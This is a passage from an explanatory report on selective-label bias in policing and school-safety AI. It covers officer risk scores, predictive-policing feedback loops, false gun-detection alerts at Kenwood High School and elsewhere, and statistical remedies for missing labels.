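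Fryer argued in *Reconciling Results on Racial Differences in Police Shootings* (2018) that a regression can recover the effect of race if race is as good as random once the controls are in place. Knox and colleagues, who quote this argument, reply that this condition is not enough when race also determines who gets into the data. In the example, race was unrelated to behaviour among the 2,000 people police saw, but was related to it among the 250 they stopped.

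Someone could also defend the usual comparison by asking only whether race affects what officers do after they stop a person. In the example, if the records distinguished serious from ambiguous behaviour, an analyst could answer this correctly for serious stops, where officers used force against 24% of Black people and 20% of white people. The analyst could not answer it for ambiguous stops, because officers stopped no white people for ambiguous behaviour. Knox and colleagues think that real records will rarely be good enough even for serious stops, because they omit things such as how threatened the officer felt.

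The objection is weaker where race could not have affected who appears in the records. Some researchers have compared traffic stops before and after dark, on the theory that officers cannot easily see a driver's race at night. Another study used crashes, where chance largely determines which officer attends. Neither method is easy to apply to shootings, which are too rare and begin in too many different ways.

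The objection matters to a developer even if the corrected estimates are too high. A department might check a force-prediction system by comparing its error rates for Black and white people in the stop records. In the example, the system could have identical error rates for both groups and still reproduce a difference in treatment that the records don't show.

### Equal error rates among people stopped

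In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) tested what happens when a developer corrects a system for fairness using data only on people in police records. They used records of New York stops in which officers suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon, and trained a simple model to predict whether a search would find one. The inputs included the police precinct, the person's sex and 30 possible reasons for suspicion.

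They then imagined police using the model to choose whom to stop and search. They set a separate cut-off for each racial group so that the model would wrongly target the same share of innocent people in every group, a standard called *equal opportunity*. Among people police had stopped, that share was 11% for all five groups. In a second version, they also equalised the share of armed people the model missed (*equalised odds*). They then estimated what both versions would do if police applied them to the city's population.

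| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Equal opportunity, people stopped | Equal opportunity, city estimate | Equalised odds, people stopped | Equalised odds, city estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

Under equal opportunity, a search policy that seemed perfectly fair in the police records would wrongly target 110 of every 1,000 innocent white people in the city and 200 of every 1,000 innocent white Hispanic people. Under equalised odds, the model missed 20% of armed people in each group among those stopped, but across the city it missed an estimated 22% of armed white people and 12% of armed white Hispanic people.

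Error rates that are equal in police records can become unequal in the general population when police give some groups more benefit of the doubt. Suppose officers stop white people only when they look very suspicious, but stop Black people for much less. The innocent white people in the records then look riskier than innocent white people in general, so the developer has to set a high cut-off for white people to keep their error rate down to 11%. The innocent Black people in the records look much like innocent Black people in general, so a lower cut-off is enough. When police apply the model to everyone, it wrongly flags a larger share of innocent Black people than of innocent white people.

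This result is compatible with bias reversal, in which biased searches make a model more favorable to the group that police search too often, because the two rest on different assumptions. Bias reversal occurs because officers act on something informative that the records omit. Kallus and Zhou assume that the records omit nothing of that kind, and the unfairness in their example comes from setting the cut-offs on an unrepresentative group. A real system could have both problems, which might or might not partly cancel out.

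Bias in stopping does not always have this effect. Kallus and Zhou prove that if a person's chance of being stopped depended only on race, the error rates would be the same in the files and in the population, because the people stopped would be a random sample of their racial group. In New York, stops also depended on the precinct, so this condition did not hold.

### How far to trust the city figures

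Nobody searched a random sample of New Yorkers, so Kallus and Zhou estimated the city figures by importance weighting. They grouped stops by race and precinct, and weighted each stop by its group's share of the city's residents divided by that group's share of stops. They took the population shares from census data and capped the weights at 10.

One of the three assumptions the method requires is that the people police might stop in a precinct are its residents. This would be badly wrong around Times Square, where most pedestrians live elsewhere.

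A second assumption behind the estimates is that, within each race and precinct, people whom police didn't stop have the same other details as people they did. Those details include the officer's reasons for suspicion, such as a "furtive movement", but people whom police ignored were probably less likely to have done anything suspicious. With more realistic details, the model might target fewer innocent people in every group, and the gaps between groups could be smaller or larger.

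The third assumption is that, among people with the same recorded details, those police stopped were no more likely to have a weapon than those they did not stop. This fails if officers acted on something they did not record, like the bulge under a jacket in the earlier example. Some statistical methods for selective labels do not need this assumption. The method in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (Khan, Tamer and Yao, 2025) first estimates how people were selected, then uses the result to correct the estimate of the outcome. But it needs the recorded details of the people who were not selected, and stop-and-frisk files contain nothing about people police did not stop.

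The 20% figure for white Hispanic people is therefore not a reliable forecast. The study is much stronger evidence that equal error rates in police records do not guarantee equal error rates on the street, because the rates on the street can differ even when all three assumptions hold.

The stop files also omit some stops entirely. Fryer notes that New York officers had to record a stop only if they used force, frisked or searched the person, made an arrest, or the person refused to show identification. Officers recorded many other stops anyway, and these made up about 41% of the database, but there is no count of the ones they left out. A developer who treated the database as complete would probably miss many of the calmest encounters, in which an officer asked a few questions and let the person go.

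## What systems in use have done

Gaps in police records already matter because departments use officer risk scores and patrol forecasts from models trained on such records. Gun detectors are trained on images, but American schools have used them long enough to show what can happen after a false alarm.

### Officer risk scores in Charlotte

Most large American police departments have a system that flags officers who may need training or counselling. Older systems use thresholds, such as three uses of force within 90 days. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg department in North Carolina used the same thresholds for officers on the midnight shift in a high-crime area and officers who worked mornings in the business district.

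*Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (Carton, Helsby and colleagues, 2016) describes a learned replacement that the researchers built with the department. The model received 432 details about each officer and the area they patrolled, including arrests, hours of training and recent calls involving suicides, and predicted whether the officer would have an "adverse event" in the next year. The best version was a random forest of 50 decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions about the officer, and the forest combines the trees' answers. The researchers trained it on earlier years and tested it on later ones.

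The labels came from Internal Affairs, the unit that investigates the department's own officers. An officer had an adverse event if the department upheld a complaint, ruled a use of force unjustified, or ruled a car accident or injury preventable. The labels excluded minor violations such as misuse of sick leave. The published scores combine unjustified shootings with preventable car crashes, so the model could have scored well partly by predicting which officers would crash.

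| | Older system | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and had an adverse event | 43 | 48 |
| Flagged, but had none | 624 | 427 |
| Not flagged, but had an adverse event | 40 | 35 |
| Not flagged, and had none | 802 | 999 |

The new model found 12% more of the officers who went on to have an adverse event and wrongly flagged 32% fewer of the others. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives the 32% as a fall in false negatives, but the number of officers the system missed fell only from 40 to 35.

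The older system did only slightly better than chance. It flagged 44% of all officers, including 43 of the 83 who had an adverse event, while choosing the same number at random would have caught about 37. The new model flagged 31% of officers and caught 48 of the 83, compared with about 26 expected by chance. That is an improvement, but nine out of ten officers it flagged had no adverse event that year. This error rate may be acceptable if a flag leads to a conversation with a supervisor, but the flags would be a poor basis for discipline.

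A later paper, *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), gives different figures. It reports that a model for an unnamed police department flagged 10% to 15% more high-risk officers and cut the false positive rate by 40%. The department is probably Charlotte-Mecklenburg, since the kinds of data match. The larger gain may come from a later version of the model. After a pilot in 2016, the department began using the model in November 2017. Of the 100 officers with the highest scores, 28 had an adverse event. The researchers also found that the model's flags were wrong more often for divorced officers and, to a lesser extent, for Black officers.

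Carton and colleagues also tried to predict which *dispatches* would end in an adverse event. Only about one in 10,000 did, so they assembled a dataset in which one in ten did. The model scored 0.478 on this dataset, using a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.18 for random guessing. They warned that it would do worse in realistic conditions. As a rough estimate, if its precision and recall were both 0.478, it wrongly flagged about 6% of ordinary dispatches. At the real rate of adverse events, only about one in 1,200 flagged dispatches would end in one.

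In this experiment, information about the call was more useful for predicting adverse events than information about the officer. Without details of the dispatch, such as how far the officer had to travel, the model did no better than chance. A score assigned to an officer can't account for the next call, so it may miss much of what leads to an adverse event.

### Misconduct that never becomes a label

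Carton and colleagues assumed that Internal Affairs records were a reasonable picture of misconduct, but said this could be wrong. Many departments screen complaints before recording them, officers don't always report what they did, and Charlotte settled almost all cases without an outside agency. An officer's earlier Internal Affairs records were also the model's best predictors, so the same unit supplied both the labels and the most useful inputs. If investigators always believed an officer, that officer would look safe in both.

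If investigators missed misconduct at random, the model would underestimate everyone's risk but could still rank officers correctly. The ranking goes wrong if some officers are better at avoiding a ruling against them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 officers in one unit commit misconduct, and investigators uphold complaints against 10 of them. In another unit of 1,000, 40 officers commit misconduct, and investigators uphold complaints against 20. A model trained on these rulings would put the risk at 1% in the first unit and 2% in the second, although misconduct is two and a half times as common in the first.

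The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. It used records of 12,000 to 13,000 Chicago officers a year from 2010 to 2018. Members of the public and supervisors made an average of 2,915 complaints a year about conduct on duty, and investigators upheld 3.1% of them, or about 90. The main model predicted whether an officer's on-duty conduct over the next two years would lead to an upheld complaint.

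The researchers worried that they might have built a "clout predictor". If well-connected officers could get complaints dismissed, a model trained on upheld complaints would learn who lacked connections. They write the recorded outcome as

recorded misconduct = true misconduct + error

A model predicts the sum of the two, so its score includes any part of the error that can be predicted from an officer's record.

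The researchers used a change in Chicago to test for this. From 2017, investigators upheld a much larger share of complaints against officers, probably because officers had started wearing body cameras and the city had overhauled the investigating agency. Total complaints, reports of force and police shootings all fell, so a rise in misconduct is an unlikely explanation. The researchers trained one model on the earlier records and another on the later ones, then compared which officers each model flagged in 2017 and how many of those officers later had a complaint upheld.

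| Officers | Later misconduct |
|---|---|
| Flagged by both models | 27% |
| Flagged only by the model trained on later records | 22.1% |
| Flagged only by the model trained on earlier records | 6% |
| All officers | 2.9% |

Because of its poorer labels, the earlier model missed a group of officers who were more than seven times as likely as average to have an upheld complaint. It still had some predictive value, since even the officers that only it flagged had upheld complaints at twice the average rate.

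The later model had an advantage because its training cases came from the same period as the test. The researchers partly ruled this out as the explanation by repeating the comparison with complaints about off-duty conduct, where they found no such contrast. More seriously, the test can reveal only errors that changed in 2017. If some officers had enough influence to avoid a ruling both before and after the reform, both models would score them as safe, and the later records would seem to confirm those scores.

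Complaints that investigators did not uphold also helped predict misconduct. Removing them from the inputs reduced the model's predictive ability by nearly half. In a simpler comparison, the researchers flagged every officer with an upheld complaint in the past five years, about 7% of the force, and then an equal number of officers with the most complaints of any kind. In the first group, 3% later had an upheld complaint, compared with 5% in the second.

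One explanation is that many of the rejected complaints were true. Another is that busy officers attract complaints whatever they do, but this seems to be only a partial explanation. Differences in assignment and activity, such as numbers of arrests, explained 41% of the variation in risk scores, and 70% of the flagged officers would still have been flagged if the scores had been adjusted for those differences. Investigators might also be more willing to uphold a complaint against an officer who has already had many, in which case past complaints would partly predict the investigators' behaviour rather than the officer's.

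Even with better labels, most misconduct would come from officers whom the model rates as fairly safe. Of the 1% of officers with the highest predicted risk, only 12.3% had an upheld complaint about their conduct on duty, though this was 6.7 times the average rate. The top 5% included 22% of the officers who went on to have such a complaint. If a training course reduced misconduct by 20%, close to the reduction in use of force that Dube and colleagues found in Chicago, giving it to that 5% would prevent only about 4% of these cases. Ranking officers by their number of complaints over the past two years identified about a quarter fewer of the officers who later had an upheld complaint than the model did, but a small department could do it with a spreadsheet.

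### How patrol forecasts can lock in

Officers who know their risk score may change their behaviour, but the score doesn't choose which complaints people make. A patrol forecast has a more direct effect on its own training data, through the kind of loop that Asaro predicted for automated patrols. It has four steps:

1. The software estimates how much crime each district will have, based on recorded crimes.
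2. The department sends more patrols to the districts with higher estimates.
3. Those patrols find crimes that nobody would otherwise have recorded.
4. The developer adds these crimes to the records and retrains the software.

Suppose a city has two districts and 1,000 patrols a month. A patrol has a 12% chance of finding a crime in district A and a 10% chance in district B. The department starts by sending 500 patrols to each, and they find 60 crimes in A and 50 in B. It then divides the next month's patrols in proportion to the crimes found, so A gets 545 and B gets 455. These find about 65 and 45 crimes, and the following month A gets 590 patrols.

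Each round multiplies the ratio of patrols in A to patrols in B by 1.2, which is the ratio of the two rates.

| Times retrained | Share of patrols in district A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 97% |

Dividing patrols in proportion to crime alone would give A about 55% of them. The software would still pass an ordinary accuracy test. After ten rounds it forecasts that 86% of crimes will be in A, and the next month's records show 88%, because hardly anyone is looking in B.

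This can happen even if the two districts have the same crime rate. If both rates were 10% and the department had begun by sending 60% of its patrols to A, then on average 60% of the crimes found each month would be in A. The records would seem to confirm the original choice, and nothing would push the split back toward 50%. In a real city, chance would also shift the split from month to month.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a mathematical model to prove why such a loop occurs and linked its severity to the difference in crime rates between areas. They also showed how to change the software's input data so that it learns the true rates, without altering the software. In the two-district example, the department could divide the crimes found in each district by the number of patrols it sent there. This gives 12 and 10 crimes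 per 100 patrols, however the department splits its patrols. The correction needs overlap, meaning some patrols in every district, because the rate for a district with no patrols would be zero divided by zero.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they don't depend on where the patrols are. If residents also report 60 crimes a month in A and 50 in B, and the software counts them with the others, A's share of patrols settles at about 59% instead of approaching 100%. The loop should therefore be much weaker for burglary than for drug offences, though a burglary forecast would still go wrong if people in one district had stopped calling the police.

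The best-known simulation with real records dates from 2016, when the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac applied a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, then a leading commercial crime-forecasting system, to police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find more crime in the places they targeted, the forecasts for those places rose further. The simulation shows how the algorithm would respond to such records, but PredPol's developers said they did not use it to forecast drug crime.

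Evidence from street patrols is more reassuring. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, the department sent officers to places chosen by the algorithm on some days and by a human analyst on others. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler reported in 2018 that the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol, so they had an interest in the result. The comparison could also miss a bias that the algorithm shared with the analysts, who worked from much the same crime records. A trial that compares days within a few months is poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop that builds up over many rounds of retraining. The trial is evidence against a large immediate effect on who gets arrested, at least for forecasts of mostly reported crimes.

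Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023, after SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took over some of its staff and patents. In 2023 the news site The Markup found that fewer than 100 of about 23,600 Geolitica forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a crime that police later recorded. Patrol forecasting has continued in other products. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of profiling alone to predict that a particular person will commit a crime, but it does not ban forecasts about places. It is unclear how many American police departments still used patrol forecasts in 2026, because departments have no general duty to disclose what software they buy.

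### The alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, several students were waiting for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. One of them was eating Doritos. The school's cameras ran gun detection software from a company called Omnilert, and it raised an alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

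- 7:04 p.m. The software sent an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. Two school safety officials and a member of the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m. The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- 7:23 p.m. The first officer arrived, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

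Police found no gun. According to a lawsuit that four of the students later filed, officers drew their guns on the students, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

The human check cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the software had sent the alert to fifteen people, and not all of them noticed the cancellation. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings in November 2025. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. According to the inspector general, someone viewing it this way on a phone could miss the cancellation text. The principal noticed it only after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

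The alert also became more definite as people passed it on. The software had flagged a possible gun for review. The officers heard that there was a person with a weapon, but not that the software was uncertain or what the reviewers had decided.

Omnilert and the inspector general gave different explanations for the alert. A spokesperson for Omnilert said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the software had responded to the position and angle of the student's hand and had not detected the bag as a threat. The student was holding an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers", near his hip or pocket.

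Both explanations may be partly right, since the frame contained a hand and an object together, but they suggest different gaps in the training data. If the lighting caused the alert, the training data may have included too few shiny objects in bad light. If the hand caused it, the software may have learned a shortcut like the one that seems to affect detectors using body pose, because few of its training images showed a hand in that position without a gun. Omnilert could test this by removing the bag from the original frame and leaving the hand as it was, then restoring the bag and changing the lighting, to see which edit stopped the alert. Without such a test or access to the training images, both explanations are guesses about what the model learned.

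The inspector general also found that the software "did not show any bias", reasoning that it considers only a moving object and not a person's race or gender. The student's grandfather doubted that the technology was safe for Black people, especially those with dark skin, and asked whether the principal would have reported white students. A detector with no input for race could still raise more false alarms for dark-skinned hands, for instance if dark objects stand out less clearly against them in poor light. Checking this would require comparing false alarms per sighting across groups, because a single incident can't show whether the rates differ. No test of the software could answer the grandfather's question about the principal, which concerns a human decision.

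On November 17, 2026, the four current and former students sued Omnilert, the county, its police department and the school district. Kelleher reports in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that they claim the defendants violated their rights to due process and to freedom from unreasonable searches. According to the lawsuit, the principal later texted "It was a bag of chips" to administrators with four laughing emoji. A lawyer for the students said that all the officers had photos of one of the boys holding a bag of chips, and that the case was about people letting AI "substitute for their judgment". No court has yet tested these allegations. If the officers had looked at those photos before they arrived, the case would be a strong example of an alert outweighing evidence that people could check themselves.

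### Why almost all gun alerts are false

The Kenwood alert was one of thousands in the district since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police, according to the inspector general. This sounds like proof of a bad detector, but a very good one would produce the same figure if guns were rare enough. Let g be the share of sightings that include a gun, d the share of guns the software detects, and f the share of harmless sightings that set off a false alarm. Then

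share of alerts that are real = g · d / [g · d + (1 − g) · f]

Suppose one sighting in a million includes a gun, and the software detects 99% of guns and raises a false alarm on one harmless sighting in 10,000. A million sightings would produce about one real alert and 100 false ones, so 99% of the alerts would be false. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in a million harmless sightings.

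A much worse detector could have the same record. If it raised a false alarm on one sighting in 100 and guns were present in one sighting in 10,000, about 1% of its alerts would again be real. The figure is also little help in estimating how many guns a detector misses. If the first detector found only half of them, about 0.5% of its alerts would be real, still under 1%.

The software might correctly detect the pistol on a school police officer's belt, and nobody would need to call the police about it. A realistic toy gun, however, might justify a call. The district's figure is based on whether a call to the police was required, so it can't even provide an exact count of false alarms.

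The number of alerts per camera would be more useful. The software watches about 9,500 cameras, according to the inspector general, and had been running in every school since spring 2024. If it produced 5,000 alerts over 18 months, each camera would raise only one about every three years, but the safety staff would receive about nine a day. If the staff or their messages failed once in 1,000 alerts, armed police would go to a school for no reason about three times a year. The harm from false alarms therefore depends heavily on what people do after each alert, and the response at Kenwood failed at that stage.

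Missed guns are harder to count. Staff review an image only when the software raises an alert, so they have no labels for footage without one. If the software missed a pistol that a student carried past a camera and later took home, the miss would not appear in the district's statistics. This is the selective labels problem again, except that the software's alerts, rather than an officer's decisions, determine which cases anyone examines.

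### A clarinet in Florida and a shooting in Nashville

ZeroEyes software flagged a student carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, and the school went into lockdown. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes sends possible detections to its own analysts, who are supposed to confirm them before anyone contacts the school or police. The analysts in the Oviedo case apparently made the same mistake as the software, whereas the reviewers at Kenwood recognised the mistake but the principal missed their message.

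A human check adds less protection if the images that confuse the software also confuse people. Suppose the software raises 1,000 false alarms and reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of ordinary images. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's, ten false alarms get through. But the software has already picked out the images that look most like guns, and if reviewers wrongly confirm 10% of those, 100 get through. The principal's message asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like a rifle. If so, the pose could have misled the analysts as well as the software.

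Omnilert's software also failed to detect a real gun at Antioch High School in Nashville on January 22, 2025. A 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing a 16-year-old and wounding another student before he killed himself. The software was running at the time. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that, according to the company, there were cameras at the location but the gun was not visible to any camera "running visual gun detection". That statement leaves open whether a camera without the software had a view of the gun. Omnilert has since advised schools to turn on detection for every eligible camera.

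The model in Nashville never received a picture of the weapon, so better training images would not have helped. Earlier detection might have helped if the student had shown the gun on the way to the cafeteria. Once he started firing, there was very little time. Vendors say detecting a gun, checking the image and sending an alert takes less than five seconds, but police at Kenwood took about six minutes to arrive after the principal's call.

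These three incidents show that such failures can happen in schools that follow the vendor's model of software plus human review, but not how often they happen. Reporters heard about Kenwood and Oviedo because the alarms led to drawn guns and a lockdown, while thousands of alerts that staff cancelled made no news. The incidents also don't show that gaps in training data caused the false alarms, although that would fit the laboratory tests in which detectors did worse on images with phones and similar objects. The Nashville shooting provides evidence about camera placement but almost none about the detector's accuracy.

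### What vendors disclose

Outsiders could judge the role of training data better if vendors described it. The most specific public detail about ZeroEyes's training set, in Jacobs's account, is that it includes images of more than 100 types of firearm. That figure gives some indication of how many kinds of gun the software might recognise, but not of how often it will raise false alarms, which depends on the harmless objects, such as clarinets, in its training images. The public accounts of the Kenwood case include no comparable description of Omnilert's training images, even though both explanations of the alert depend on what those images showed.

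Vendors also give totals without the numbers needed to interpret them. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but a buyer would also need to know how many it missed and how many false alarms its analysts received. The company has released little public data on any of this. Seminole County's school district, which includes Lawton Chiles, pays $250,000 for the service and declined to say whether it had ever stopped a real threat. ZeroEyes also says there is no risk of bias based on skin color because it does not use facial recognition, but a detector can be less accurate for some people without identifying anyone. The inspector general's finding about Omnilert has the same weakness.

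Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which sells AI-based scanners for school entrances, of making deceptive claims about how reliably they detected weapons. One of its scanners had missed a hunting knife that a student in Utica, New York, later used to stab a classmate. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and required it to let schools cancel their contracts. Evolv's scanners have also led to at least one arrest over a loaded gun in a student's backpack, but individual successes don't show what share of weapons the scanners detect.

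## What has been tried as a remedy

Most methods for repairing labels come from medicine and child welfare. Decisions in those fields also determine which outcomes anyone can observe, but the records are better than police records, and researchers can sometimes check the results. No published study appears to have tested these methods on police shootings.

### Cases on which experts agree

Workers at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. The county learns whether a child needed to be placed outside the home only if a worker opens an investigation. Types of calls that workers always dismiss have no recorded outcomes, so importance weighting cannot help with them.

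In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova proposed filling this gap with the workers' own decisions. The developer first trains a model to predict whether a worker would investigate a call. If the predicted chance is below 5%, the developer assumes the workers are right and labels the call "no placement". Other calls have a label only if someone investigated. Applied to policing, the method would label parents pushing prams "unarmed", because officers almost never search them, and the system could learn from these cases.

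The researchers tried this on 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014. The added labels made no difference to overall accuracy, because workers consistently dismissed very few kinds of call. The researchers then altered the data so that workers dismissed far more calls and were always right to do so. On the altered data, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and the added labels helped. But the method assumes that experts who agree are correct, and the altered data guaranteed that they were.

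In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. They used real vital signs from an emergency department and simulated 20 experts deciding which patients needed priority. The outcome label was whether the patient was admitted to hospital, which misses some patients who need priority. Each score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who needs priority above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

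| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts' decisions | Trained on experts' decisions where they agree, outcomes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate about most patients, random about the rest | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

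The method copies a decision only if experts make it at least 95% of the time, so it mostly ignored a bias that affected 80% of decisions. It also checks whether the apparent agreement comes from just one or two experts. It would not copy the officers in the invented example, who fired in 60 of 100 encounters with people holding phones. But if a department had taught all its officers to fire at a particular movement, the method would treat their shared mistake as expertise. No one could detect this from the records, because they look the same whether the officers are all right or all wrong.

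### Estimating labels for people nobody checked

A developer who enters "unarmed" for everyone whom police did not search passes on the bias in the searches. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, studied the same mistake in hospital data, where developers often count untested patients as healthy. Applied to searches, their method would work like this:

1. Train a weapon model on the people police searched.
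2. Train a search model on everyone in the records, to predict whom police search.
3. Give each unsearched person the weapon model's estimate as a provisional label, such as 30%.
4. Retrain the weapon model on all the labels, with an adjustment that lowers its estimates for unsearched people. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

This is a form of *expectation-maximisation*, a standard technique that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses. For an unsearched person, step 4 minimises

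L(q, ŷ) + q · L(0, ŷ · t)

where L is the loss, q the provisional label, ŷ the new estimate and t the probability of a search. If q is 30%, the best new estimate is about 29% for someone with a 10% chance of being searched and 24% for someone with a 90% chance. The larger cut is meant to offset the tendency of such records to exaggerate the risk of people whom police search often. If t is zero, the second term disappears and the estimate stays at 30%, so the method learns nothing about people whom police never search.

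Chang and Wiens tested the method on 5,301 hospital patients, predicting who would develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 90% of the patients had taken the relevant test, so the researchers could hide some of the results and still know nearly all the right answers. On the ranking measure used in the table above, the method scored 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the best alternative and 0.633 for a model trained on every label. On simulated data, it scored 0.787, below the 0.815 for a model trained only on the tested people, but its accuracy differed less between the two simulated groups.

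The method assumes that race affects whom police search but does not help predict who has a weapon once the other recorded details are known. It also assumes that officers do not act on unrecorded signs of a weapon, such as a bulge under a jacket. Newer work still needs assumptions of this kind. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact results only if the recorded details account for which labels are missing and every kind of case has some chance of a label. Without those conditions, it can give only a range of possible answers in some cases. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which deals with selective labels and distribution shift together, builds on estimators that combine a model of who gets a label with a model of the outcome. In simple settings, these estimators are right in large samples if either model is right. This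 protects against one badly chosen model, but not against officers acting on signs that were never recorded.

### Asking experts what would have happened

After a shooting, nobody can observe what the person would have done if the officer had held fire. Doctors face a similar problem when they withdraw life support from a comatose patient, because they cannot then learn whether the patient would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, the withdrawal of life support or a fatal complication made it impossible to know whether they would have recovered. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

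The researchers compared models that used the estimates to different degrees. Two of the neural networks ranked the patients with known outcomes almost equally well but gave very different probabilities.

| | Ranking score, known outcomes | Mean squared error, known outcomes | Average distance from experts' estimates, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
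| Also trained to follow the experts closely | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

A hospital that looked only at the ranking score would think the two networks were interchangeable. Following the experts made the probabilities much worse for patients with known outcomes, including those who did recover. It may have made them better for the other 1,429, but that depends on whether the experts were right, which no one can check.

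A panel could similarly estimate whether someone police shot would have hurt anyone. Its members would probably disagree, as annotators do about force, and if they relied on the officer's report, they could repeat the officer's mistake. The estimates might still be useful for testing. If two systems gave similar outputs for encounters where officers did not shoot but very different outputs for those where they did, a department would know that its ordinary test had missed a large difference between the systems.

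### Decisions made at random

Random selection can provide unbiased labels. The US tax service audits a random sample of returns as well as those it finds suspicious. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits in a 2023 study of racial disparities. They found that the service was auditing Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of others, and that choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax would not have resulted in Black taxpayers being audited at a higher rate. Ordinary audits could not have supported that comparison, because the service had chosen whom to investigate.

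For shootings, the equivalent would be to decide at random whether an officer fires, which is unacceptable. Searching pedestrians at random would be less deadly, but American police generally need a reason to suspect a particular person before searching them. New York police have searched bags at subway entrances by a fixed count, such as every tenth passenger, and a federal appeals court upheld the practice in 2006. But passengers could refuse and leave, and someone with a gun had an obvious reason to do so, so even these labels were partly selective.

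A department can more easily randomise which *records* it checks. Suppose it draws 300 body-camera videos at random from encounters in which officers reported no force. If reviewers find no force in any of them, the department can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such encounters involved unreported force. This review would test Knox and colleagues' assumption that police record every use of force.

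Random checks work poorly for very rare events. If one sighting in a million includes a gun, reviewers who looked at 10,000 random sightings that had triggered no alert would have at most a 1% chance of finding a gun the software had missed. A school would learn more by having someone carry a replica past its cameras while the building was empty, although this would again test the software on a staged attack.

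### Collecting the missing cases

Adding the missing cases is the most direct remedy for gaps in the training inputs. Olmos and colleagues added pictures of hands holding phones and pens to the training set of their pistol detector. In 2020, Francisco Pérez-Hernández and colleagues trained on pictures of pistols and knives as well as pictures of phones, banknotes, purses and cards held in similar ways, and reported fewer false alarms.

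It is hard to know which images to collect. A developer might think of phones but not clarinets. A school district's cancelled alerts could help, since most show a harmless object or pose that the software mistook for a gun. Baltimore County's reviewers had thousands of these alerts. Adding their images to the training set would help correct mistakes the model has actually made, but it would not reveal guns the software had missed. Adding too many harmless images without new images of guns could also make it miss more guns.

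A developer can also create new combinations from existing pictures. Models that identify animals in wildlife-camera photographs tend to associate them with the background at each camera, so in 2023 Irena Gao and colleagues cut animals out of some photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other cameras. This and similar changes, each designed for one dataset, improved performance in unfamiliar settings by 3 to 15 percentage points on three datasets. Pasting the same hand, first with a pistol and then with a phone, into pictures of many school corridors might stop a gun detector from relying on the hand or the corridor. Like random brightening, this works only on shortcuts the developer already suspects.

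### Testing on places kept out of training

A developer can look for unsuspected shortcuts by training the system without data from an entire city, camera system or year, then testing it on that data. The cross-source scores in CCTV-Gun came from such a test.

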